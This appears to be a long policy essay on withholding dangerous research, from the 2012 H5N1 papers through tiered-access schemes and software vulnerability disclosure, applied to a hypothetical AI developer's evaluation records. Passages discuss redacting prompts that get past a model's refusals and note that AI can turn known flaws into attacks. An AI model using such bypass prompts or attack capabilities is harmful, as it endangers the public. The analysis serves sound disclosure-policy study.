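NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. A public laboratory abroad might have had to give its copy to anyone who requested it. The US FOIA creates a similar difficulty, since an agency can't use it to release a record to only one person. Still, Gottron and Shea's account focuses on export controls, treaty obligations and administration, so FOIA was probably a secondary problem.

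Other countries also had a claim to the results. WHO members adopted a framework in 2011 under which countries share flu virus samples and in return share the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could see redaction as rich countries keeping those benefits for themselves. If those countries had stopped sending samples, everyone would have been less prepared for a pandemic.

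Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, recalled being told in March that legal and security obstacles ruled out sharing the details with only some people, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. The March votes therefore don't show that the board had come to see redaction as a mistake.

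### The votes of 29–30 March

Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers to clarify the results and explain the benefits and safety measures. The board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Kawaoka's paper worried members less because his team had used a less virulent virus. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on both sides.

| Issue | The majority | The six who opposed Fouchier's paper |
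|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the data soon? | Probably not. The data were not "immediately enabling", because the viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes. Fouchier's viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the original strain |
| Would publication help surveillance? | It might improve the monitoring of animals and people, and help officials choose and stockpile vaccines | Not soon. Existing systems could not spot such a virus in time, and the laboratory results might distract them from more important changes in nature |
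| What about international trust? | Other countries might think the US was withholding health information, which could damage cooperation | Cooperation was essential, but it was unlikely to deliver the full benefits in the near term |

The two sides had the same data but disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, told the Senate committee that ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who opposed publication, replied that the virus did kill ferrets when researchers infected them directly, as natural H5N1 does. Both statements could be true. Keim said the experiments had used relatively few ferrets, so some of the data were not definitive.

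The members who voted for publication still thought that some details should stay out of a journal. The board wanted Fouchier to clarify several scientific points, and it said the paper should not include any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly dangerous and transmissible. If such information appeared later, the board would have to reconsider.

The minority had the better argument about surveillance in the short term. Inglesby pointed out that laboratories were analysing very few bird flu sequences as outbreaks happened, and officials would cull an infected flock whatever mutations they found. Fauci answered that basic research often takes a long time to prove useful. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to publish every detail in 2012 instead of a few years later.

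HHS accepted the recommendations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Its editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details from papers or restricting them to selected readers in future.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who had voted against Fouchier's paper, sent NIH a long complaint on 12 April, and somebody leaked it to *Nature*. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm called the agenda and the choice of speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Researchers with an interest in publication had spoken, while independent experts he had recommended were not there. He called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.

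NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, that NIH had received no names from him, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough and helpful. She and Osterholm contradicted each other about the names, and only their correspondence could show who was right.

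Keim's testimony partly supports Osterholm. He agreed that the list of speakers was biased, but he thought the members, as experienced scientists, could allow for that, and they had questioned Fouchier for over two hours. They were much less able to judge the briefing, in which intelligence officials told them that publication would add little risk of misuse and that withholding the papers would have serious political consequences. The supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing, so members had to accept the assessment largely on trust. Keim believed the assessment greatly influenced their decisions.

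The board was also in a delicate position because NIH managed it and had funded the research. Many members depended on NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in voting to publish both papers. The 12–6 vote is therefore weaker evidence that publication was safe than a vote by people who could examine the threat assessment and had no ties to the funder would have been, though none of this proves the decision was wrong.

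### The Dutch export licence

After the American decision, the Dutch government told Fouchier that its own export restrictions still applied, so he could not send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence. He argued that the rules exempted his work as basic scientific research. He also said that once *Science* formally had the paper, the journal would have a right to publish it under the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech. The government therefore had a reason to act before he submitted it.

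Dutch officials discussed the matter with experts on 23 April. Fouchier then applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it within days. *Science* published the paper on 22 June 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, went to court to establish that he had not needed a licence for the paper. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government, interpreting the exemption for basic research narrowly because the rules are meant to prevent the spread of weapons. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in July 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence, so it remained unclear to Dutch scientists whether similar papers would need one.

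The export licence requirement gave the Dutch government more power over the paper than HHS ever had, but only because the author and the publisher were in different countries. It would not have stopped Fouchier from publishing in a Dutch journal, although the government might have argued that this was also an export. American export controls have a similar gap. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2017) points out that they don't apply when one US citizen gives information to another inside the country.

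### The 1918 virus and the botulinum toxin

In 2005 scientists published the remaining genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed around 50 million people, and reported that they had rebuilt the virus. The same advisory board, then only months old, reviewed the work at short notice. It approved full publication but suggested changes to the text of the paper in *Science*, and the journal published the paper without them. Keim later regretted that the board had not had more time, because a longer debate might have produced a policy before the H5N1 papers arrived.

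No attack or accidental outbreak involving the rebuilt virus is publicly known. This is reassuring but doesn't show that publication was safe, since very few people would have had both the skill and the wish to misuse what was published. The danger has also changed. Ordering long stretches of DNA has become much cheaper, which helps an attacker, but by 2010 researchers had found that the vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice against the 1918 virus. The board could not have foreseen either development in detail when it gave its advice.

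In October 2013 researchers at California's public health department described a bacterium, taken from a sick infant, that appeared to make a new type of botulinum toxin. They believed existing antitoxins would not work against it. They published the discovery but, unlike in the H5N1 case, withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until doctors had a treatment.

The fear turned out to be exaggerated. Other scientists who obtained the strain concluded that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and an existing antitoxin neutralised it in tests. The researchers had made their secrecy conditional on the lack of a treatment, so it ended once there was one, and the sequence was public by 2015. But few outsiders could check the claim without the strain and the sequence, so secrecy probably prolonged the mistake. An AI developer that withholds a frightening result could prolong a mistake in the same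 way if, for instance, its graders had marked wrong answers as correct.

### US policy since 2012

The government released its first general policy on "dual-use research of concern" while the board was meeting in March 2012. The term means life sciences research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered federally funded work that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins in any of seven types of experiment. Agencies had to find such projects and agree on ways to reduce the risk, such as changing the experiment or planning how to communicate the results. If that was not enough, they could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it. NIH checked 381 outside projects and 404 of its own and found ten that qualified. All ten were outside projects, and seven concerned influenza.

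This moved much of the scrutiny to before there were any results to withhold. Review at the publication stage was already late for Fouchier's work, which he had described at a conference in Malta in September 2011, a month before the board saw his paper.

The board also tried to define when a paper on bird flu should not circulate freely. NSABB's *Draft Report for discussion by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (November 2012) lists four warning signs: the research creates a virus that could do substantial harm, the danger is near, countermeasures are poor, and a reader would need little extra information or expertise. Authors could then change the paper's content, delay its publication or restrict its distribution. Controlled access was still only a subject for international discussion.

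A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other research institutions to review their own work. That October, the White House also paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a special review before funding. Journals still had no agreed rule for deciding which papers to change or reject. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, told the National Academies in 2016 that the journal had sought technical assessments of six worrying papers over two years and had rejected none over the risk.

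In May 2024 the White House announced a single policy to replace the earlier ones. It covered more pathogens and encouraged institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that makes a pathogen more harmful) and required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The order also called for a public source of information about such research, as long as it did not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. The White House missed the September deadline and had not published the new policy by the start of 2026.

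These policies gave officials more chances to stop or change a dangerous experiment, but none created the secure system for sharing results that the board had called a critical need in 2012.

### Lessons for AI evaluations

Repeating Fouchier's experiment would have required a high-containment laboratory, live ferrets and considerable skill, whereas anyone with an account can put new questions to an AI model in minutes. If Aldermoor blacks out a prompt that gets past Heron's refusals but leaves Heron online unchanged, an attacker who reads the report knows that such a prompt exists and can look for another, so the redaction may delay them by only days.

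Aldermoor can repair or withdraw Heron as long as it runs the model on its own servers, whereas nobody could alter H5N1 to make Fouchier's paper harmless. A prompt that no longer works is usually safe to publish, unless it also works on other models. If people have already downloaded Heron, Aldermoor's position is closer to Fouchier's, because it can't repair or withdraw their copies.

Someone who retests a model can't recreate everything in the evaluation record. An attacker can ask Heron the same laboratory questions but won't know which answers are right without the scoring key, so redacting the key should give longer protection than redacting a prompt. Correct instructions in a transcript also stay dangerous after Aldermoor fixes the model. The H5N1 papers are a fairly close precedent for redacting these parts of the record.

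Retesting also reduces the need to publish hazardous details. Other virologists could not properly check Fouchier's result without his methods, but an independent evaluator with access to Heron can write its own private questions and see whether it reaches the same conclusion as Aldermoor. The evaluator would need the same version of the model and, if Aldermoor tested with the safeguards off, permission to do the same. Members of the public usually have neither, so retesting helps them only if someone they trust has both.

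The sharing problem should also be easier to solve for AI. The details of the H5N1 papers could have helped flu laboratories, vaccine makers and animal health services worldwide, while Heron's most dangerous transcripts are needed mainly by a few developers, government institutes and specialist evaluators. These groups can agree on storage, access and penalties before a test begins, whereas HHS asked for the redactions first and then tried to design the sharing scheme in about three months.

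They would also need to check export law in advance. If Aldermoor's transcripts contained controlled information about a pathogen, sending them to a British evaluator or showing them to a foreign employee in California could require a licence. A promise to keep the results confidential might make a licence requirement more likely, as it did for the flu researchers. The argument about international trust applies less well here, because no country has to send Aldermoor virus samples. But a foreign government that lets its hospitals use Heron may reasonably object if only American officials can see the worst results.

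The board's majority accepted publication partly because a reader could not readily turn the data into a weapon. That judgement has become harder to make since 2012, because a capable AI model may now supply some of the knowledge that such a reader lacks. A redaction that would have stopped a novice then may not stop one who can ask a model to fill the gap. Before Aldermoor relies on a redaction, it should give the redacted report to the best available models and see how much of the missing text they can reconstruct. It would have to repeat the check as models improve, although it could not take back a report that was already public.

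## Tiered access to hazardous information

Tiered access gives readers different amounts of detail depending on who they are, why they need it and what they agree to. The US government wanted to share the H5N1 details this way in 2012 but had no system ready, despite its experience in other fields. Federal agencies have restricted access to worst-case scenarios for chemical accidents since 1999 and to sensitive details of the power grid since 2001, and courts do something similar with evidence in lawsuits. In October 2025 *Science* published a biosecurity paper that already had an access scheme for its most sensitive data.

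### The parts of a tiered system

Suppose Aldermoor wants to let outsiders check its claim about Heron without publishing the transcripts. It could publish the conclusion, the total scores and an outline of the method, and give registered researchers the scores for each task. A few specialist evaluators could read the questions, answer key and transcripts in a secure room. The two restricted tiers would need eight parts, each of which could fail.

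| Part | What Aldermoor would have to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide which pages are dangerous | Staff restrict embarrassing pages too, or miss harmless-looking pages that are dangerous together |
| Identity check | Confirm who the applicant is | A genuine passport reveals nothing about intentions |
| Test of need | Ask why the public version isn't enough | Applicants learn which answers work, and critics struggle to prove a need for pages they haven't seen |
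| Binding terms | Get a signed promise of secrecy | Aldermoor can't easily enforce it abroad, or against someone who doesn't fear a lawsuit |
| Secure viewing | Stop readers from taking copies | Readers remember things, or the room is so inconvenient that nobody comes |
| Logging | Record who read what | Nobody examines the log, or a thief uses it to find people worth hacking |
| Appeal | Let someone else reconsider a refusal | The same company decides again |
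| Review date | Reconsider the restriction later | The date passes and nobody acts |

The threat of a lawsuit makes an honest academic more careful but is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. Stopping that person depends almost entirely on the checks made before anyone gets access.

### Chemical accident scenarios

Nearly 12,000 US facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. Residents can use this analysis to prepare for an accident, but it could also help a terrorist choose a target.

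EPA had planned to put the scenarios online, but security agencies objected. Congress then passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the scenarios from FOIA and called for rules on who could see them. The Justice Department and EPA issued those rules in August 2000.

EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing, describes 55 reading rooms that the government runs in federal buildings, most of them by appointment only. A visitor shows photo identification and signs a statement that they have not viewed the scenarios of more than ten facilities that month. They can read paper copies but not photocopy them or take them away. Staff watch the visitor and shred the copies afterwards. People who prove they live or work in an area can also see the scenarios that their local emergency planning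 committee is allowed to show them.

The monthly limit of ten facilities makes it hard to compile a national list of targets, because one person would need nearly a century to read about them all. But the limit relies heavily on the visitor's honesty, because the office that books appointments doesn't keep its information after the visit. The rooms do keep their sign-in sheets for three years, so police could check them later. Local committees hold the scenarios for their own areas. They don't have to let the public in, and if they do, they don't have to check anyone's identity, count facilities or keep records.

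Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. EPA counted 36 visits between 2022 and 2024, or 12 a year. The state and local agencies it contacted for an earlier renewal had recorded no visits. EPA estimates that it spends about $1,400 a year on staff time for visits and $3,300 on training staff at all 55 rooms, most of which probably never have a visitor. It invited comments on renewing the system in April 2025 and received none.

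EPA says visits have declined because a website publishes data from the plans. That is plausible for people who only wanted to know which plants were nearby. Distance probably matters too. The agency has acknowledged that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. The system has had too few visitors for its record to show whether its checks would stop an attacker.

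EPA also offers a much narrower service, in which people provide an address and learn whether it lies within any facility's danger zone, without seeing the scenario. EPA expects about 322 of these inquiries a year, 27 times the number of reading-room visits. An AI evaluator could similarly answer specific questions about a restricted file, such as whether the testers used the released version of a model. It would have to limit the number of questions, since many small answers can together reveal the withheld text.

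### What EPA changed in 2025 and 2026

The recent changes concern the rest of the plans, which Congress chose not to restrict. EPA put most of this information online on 1 March 2024, in a searchable tool with a map. A rule EPA issued that month also required facilities to give safety information, on request, to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles.

The EPA took the tool down in April 2025. Jacobin's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reports that chemical industry lobbyists had demanded its removal. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) pointed out in a letter to the agency that the tool had never contained the worst-case scenarios.

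In February 2026, EPA proposed restoring the tool without the map and letting people search only by county or facility name. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would also end the facilities' duty to answer requests, a duty EPA had estimated would cost them $12.8 million a year. An alternative in the proposal would keep the tool offline permanently. Comments closed on 11 May, and the tool was still offline on 22 July, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*.

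The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued in its comment that too much transparency helps terrorists and hostile states choose targets. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors public access to environmental data, objected to the limits. The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that compiling already public data can help criminals find targets, and EPA relied on that report when it dropped an earlier disclosure rule in 2019.

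There is little evidence of actual harm. EPA cites a database of 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. It includes no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant after the 1970s. The agency also knows of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to crime. This is a good argument for restoring the tool, which was online for about a year without any publicly known attack. It is a weaker argument for publishing the worst-case scenarios, because the government has restricted those for most of the period, and the restriction may have helped prevent attacks.

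EPA required disclosure in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019, restored it for people within six miles of a facility in 2024 and proposed to drop it again in 2026. Anyone who designs a restricted tier for AI evaluations should expect similar pressure to shrink the public tier. A developer that has set up a secure room could easily argue that the scores belong in it too. Aldermoor could guard against this by committing in advance to a list of items that will always stay public.

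### Details of the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and natural gas pipelines. After the attacks of September 2001, it removed detailed plans of energy facilities from its public files and told people to request them under FOIA. But FOIA exemptions would often block a company that needed the plans to develop a new energy project (FERC, 2023). In 2003, FERC therefore created a separate way for people with a legitimate need to request the plans.

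FERC calls the restricted category critical energy/electric infrastructure information and defines it as specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack, are exempt from FOIA, and reveal more than a facility's location. This last condition makes FERC's definition narrower than EPA's proposal, which would remove a map of locations.

A company that files such details must give FERC a complete version and a public version with the restricted parts removed. It must also justify the restriction. Under *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, an official called the CEII Coordinator decides whether the material qualifies and who can see it.

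Applicants must explain what they need the information for, why they can't do the work without it, whether other information would be enough, and how long they need it. FERC staff then check that the applicant is legitimate and not a security risk. The check remains valid until the end of the calendar year, and until then an approved applicant can make further requests without giving their personal details again.

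Successful applicants usually sign FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement*. They may use the material only for the purpose they stated and discuss it only with people allowed to see the same documents. They must report a breach within two business days and return or destroy the material within 15 days if FERC asks. FERC can audit them and bar them from appearing before it, and a violation can lead to fines of up to $25,000 a day.

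Recipients of restricted material from FERC may base advice on it without showing it to their clients. An AI evaluator who needs to publish a conclusion without the evidence could use the same arrangement. Journalists sign a separate version of the agreement, which strongly encourages them to consult FERC's lawyers before publishing a story based on the material. They can use the material to check an official's account, but they can't print details that would disprove it.

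In 2015 Congress gave this system a firm legal basis in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, which exempts the designated information from FOIA and from state and local public records laws. A document therefore stays protected when FERC shares it with a state agency. California's exemption for AI incident reports doesn't cover copies held by federal agencies.

A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. If it lapses, readers must still protect the material until the coordinator or a court decides that it no longer qualifies. People who object to a designation decision can appeal within FERC and then go to a federal district court.

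### Weak points in the energy system

FERC receives few requests. In 2023 it cut its estimate from 100 a year to 50 and assigned the equivalent of one employee to process them, at a cost of about $189,000. That is almost $3,800 per request, which would be affordable for a system serving a few dozen AI evaluators.

Much more sharing happens outside this system. FERC's rules cover only information the government generates or receives, so grid operators rely on their own contracts when they share the same kind of data with developers, consultants and researchers. In June 2026 a group of grid operators and utilities asked FERC for stronger rules in the Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026). New York's grid operator alone had handled between 1,421 and 2,461 data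 requests a year, mostly connected with new power projects.

An attacker can look for the weakest of these contracts. A model of power flows in one region usually includes detailed data about neighbouring regions, so a strict operator gains little if a neighbouring operator is careless. Hackers can also steal files from a contractor that follows every rule on sharing. In 2022 hackers broke into Sargent & Lundy, an engineering contractor, and the breach exposed transmission data and model files from several utilities' projects.

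The petitioners want recipients to certify that they have specific protections, such as encryption and access controls. They also warn that advanced analysis, including AI, could combine leaks that look harmless individually. Some of their other requests would give the petitioners more control by requiring applicants to ask the grid operator before going to FERC and to provide more detail about their needs. Utilities may have a commercial reason to make access difficult, because some applicants want to build competing power plants. The petitioners acknowledge that strict rules could become barriers to entry and hold back research.

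Aldermoor would face the same problem if it gave Heron's transcripts to CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and three private evaluators under five different agreements. It would be safer to use one set of terms for everyone and have readers view the transcripts on site. Remote analysis with OpenMined's software could serve the same purpose for readers who are far away.

### The protein paper and its private custodian

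Companies that make synthetic DNA use screening software to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous gene. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that some screening tools missed many computer-generated variants of proteins of concern. The researchers worked with the software suppliers on improvements, which raised detection rates considerably but left gaps.

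The team published the findings but placed the sensitive data and software with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers apply to IBBIS by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and includes a promise of confidentiality.

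The scheme also lets IBBIS release material once it is no longer hazardous and lets a trusted successor take over if IBBIS closes, two provisions that such plans often omit. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and distribution, so the scheme doesn't depend on an annual grant. Unlike the H5N1 sharing scheme, this one was ready before *Science* published the paper.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published the number of applications, approvals or refusals. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is careful, too strict or idle. IBBIS could publish yearly totals, broken down by country and type of institution, without revealing anything dangerous.

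The custodian, IBBIS, also employs the paper's second author, Tessa Alexanian, so a scientist who wanted to challenge the results would have to apply to a co-author's employer. The expert committee reduces this conflict of interest, especially if the authors take no part in its decisions.

A scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that this type of screening is weak, because it shows how hard generative AI's output is to control. The point has some merit, since a determined expert could try to build similar tools without any access committee knowing. But the scheme can still slow down people who lack that expertise, and screening companies can use the restricted data to improve their products in the meantime.

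### Court protective orders

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read them and for what purpose. Companies rely on these orders when they have to show trade secrets to a competitor's lawyers.

The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for cases involving highly sensitive information. It lets a company keep its source code on an offline computer in a secured room. The other side's outside lawyers and approved experts can inspect the code there and request limited printouts. The company can object to an expert, and the judge settles the dispute. When the case ends, the lawyers and experts must return or destroy what they received.

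Protective orders have two advantages over an ordinary contract. A judge can punish a breach as contempt of court, and both sides can argue about whether a restriction is justified. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a newspaper being sued by a religious group had obtained details of the group's donors and members through the lawsuit. The Supreme Court upheld a protective order that barred the paper from publishing those details unless it also got them from another source.

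If Aldermoor's customers sued over a false safety claim, their expert could read Heron's transcripts in this way. The standard terms are meant to protect commercial secrets, so they would need additions. They would let Aldermoor object that an expert works for a rival, but nobody would routinely check whether the expert could be trusted with instructions for making a pathogen. The parties would also have to keep the transcripts out of ordinary court filings, where secrecy is harder to obtain.

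In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed and under an existing protective order. The judge considered these safeguards sufficient to protect users' privacy. The dispute wasn't about dangerous capabilities, so it is only a loose precedent for evaluation records.

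No court appears to have ruled on sealed evidence about dangerous capabilities in the 2026 suits against AI developers. California's case against OpenAI could lead to such a ruling, because the two sides already disagree about redacted documents.

### Choosing a custodian

| | Federal agency | Private non-profit | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a refused applicant do? | Appeal and usually sue the agency | Probably nothing, unless the scheme's own rules allow an appeal | Ask the judge, if the applicant has a role in the case or a right to intervene |
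| Who can force disclosure? | Courts and Congress, plus FOIA requesters unless an exemption applies | Courts with authority over the non-profit | The judge or a higher court |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Donors or the company that deposits the data | Mostly the parties |
| What happens if it closes? | Another agency usually inherits the records | A successor takes over if the scheme has named one; otherwise the data may be lost or poorly protected | The case ends, and readers return or destroy their copies |

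A government custodian is accountable to the public, but it needs a statute like FERC's to exempt material from FOIA disclosure. CAISI has no such statute for AI evaluations. An agency is also unlikely to close suddenly, but a new administration can change who gets access, as EPA's data tool shows.

IBBIS is not subject to FOIA, and its location in Switzerland would make it harder for an American court to compel disclosure. But if Microsoft kept copies, a court could order Microsoft to produce them, which limits the legal protection a developer gains by depositing files abroad.

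Aldermoor would be a poor custodian of its own records, since it would have to decide whether its critics could see the evidence against it. An independent non-profit would be better if the contract let refused applicants appeal to an outside arbitrator and required the non-profit to publish its refusal rate. A one-time endowment would give the non-profit less reason to please Aldermoor than an annual fee would.

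### Proposals for biology and AI

Several current proposals would apply tiered access to biological AI. One is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) from NTI, the non-profit that helped create IBBIS. It would match the checks on users to the risk of each tool, and it sets out risk levels, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify them.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this framework with a policy paper in *Science*, "Biological data governance in an age of AI", which covers datasets rather than tools. The *Science* proposal would leave most biological data open and restrict a narrow set of new data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. Some data on viruses would probably qualify, since ESM3 performed worse on viral proteins when such data were left out of its training. The focus on new data is sensible because nobody can withdraw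 sequences that have been public for years, but it also means the restrictions would do little at first.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that AI providers verify their users through identity checks modelled on those used by banks, arguing that software can't reliably recognise a dangerous biological request from its wording. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their staff, and providers would look for behaviour that didn't match a user's stated research.

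Proposals for AI evaluation records, such as the Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks and the Johns Hopkins Center's secure platform, seem less developed. Biological tools and evaluation records also need different access rules, because thousands of scientists may have a good reason to use a protein design model, but only a few dozen people need to read the transcripts of a weapons test.

Vetting would burden small institutions most. A large university has staff who can certify a researcher and secure a room, but a small college or an independent scientist may not. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein design researchers, told NIST that shared code and free web servers had opened the field's tools to people without specialised computing skills. Those people would be the first to lose access. A custodian could help them by vetting individuals directly and paying for their visits,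 although this would cost more than relying on universities.

Foreign researchers may be denied access because of their country, whatever their own record. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases, which hold genetic and other data from human volunteers. A country-wide ban is simple to enforce, and a custodian can't easily vet a scientist whose government might demand the data. But the ban excludes honest researchers, and it doesn't stop a foreign agent who works at an American university. A similar ban on access to AI evaluations would prevent scientists in those countries from checking American claims about models used there.

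The hardest objection to tiered access is that approved readers may themselves misuse or leak the information. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. He would have passed almost any check of identity, affiliation or need. Leaks are probably more common than attacks by insiders, and the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of readers. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred.

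A custodian that admits more small and foreign institutions therefore takes on more risk, even if every new reader is as trustworthy as the first. It can reduce the risk by splitting the material. One evaluator could check how Aldermoor marked Heron's answers in virology while another checked chemistry, and neither would need the whole file. But both could miss an error that shows up only when someone compares the two halves.

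## Delayed release and vulnerability disclosure

Delayed release means withholding the details of a dangerous finding until defenders have had time to act, and then publishing them. It is easier to keep the details secret for three months than forever. Computer security has the longest experience with delayed release. Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which AI developers have adapted for the thousands of flaws their models now find.

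### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that strangers can read patients' records through a hospital scheduling program. She sends a private report to the vendor, the company that makes the program, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The vendor's engineers confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and release it as an update. The researcher then publishes a description so that hospitals know why they need the update and can check that it works.

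If a vendor doesn't answer a researcher who has reported a flaw, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how it tries to verify a report, contacts the vendor and plans the publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally makes the flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

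Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install it. The team also offers up to 14 extra days to a vendor that commits to finishing a fix in that time (Google Project Zero, 2019).

| When the vendor releases a fix | When Project Zero publishes the details |
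|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 |
| Day 88 | Day 118 |
| Day 100, after an agreed extension | Day 120 at the latest |
| Not by day 90, with no fix expected within 14 days | Day 90 |

Both organisations make exceptions. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero shortens the deadline to seven days. CERT/CC may publish sooner when a threat is especially serious, and later when the remedy requires a change to a technical standard.

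### Why the deadline is fixed

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to make vulnerabilities public. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor pays for the fix, but its customers bear most of the risk of waiting, so the vendor has little reason to hurry unless someone sets a deadline.

Waiting to disclose a flaw does harm mainly because attackers often find the same flaw independently. Google Project Zero considers this common enough to justify a deadline. According to CERT/CC, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

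One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers users. Project Zero replies that its reports usually cover only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could manage without the report. This reply is weaker now that AI can do some of that work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model turned publicly known flaws into working attacks without human help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw.

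When expertise is easier to obtain, less skilled attackers can use a published report, which is a reason to delay publication longer. But attackers are also more likely to find the flaw themselves before the report comes out, so there is a case for shorter delays too. Anthropic seems to give more weight to the second argument. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for the two most serious categories and 45 for the rest. The company will still generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details.

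OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to strict timelines and says the company will usually publish only with the vendor's consent, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or a vendor that fails to act. This gives overworked volunteers more time, but it is close to the arrangement that Google's researchers abandoned.

### What deadlines have achieved

Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 findings from Google's Project Zero within 90 days and another 238 during an extension. Google published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a fix. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

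These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Google also has more influence over vendors than most people who report flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that carry no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from vendors handling other people's reports more slowly.

Independent evidence also makes it plausible that software vendors hurry to fix flaws before they become public. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and another database to estimate that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw was public. This estimate measures the effect of publication itself, so the effect of expecting publication is an inference.

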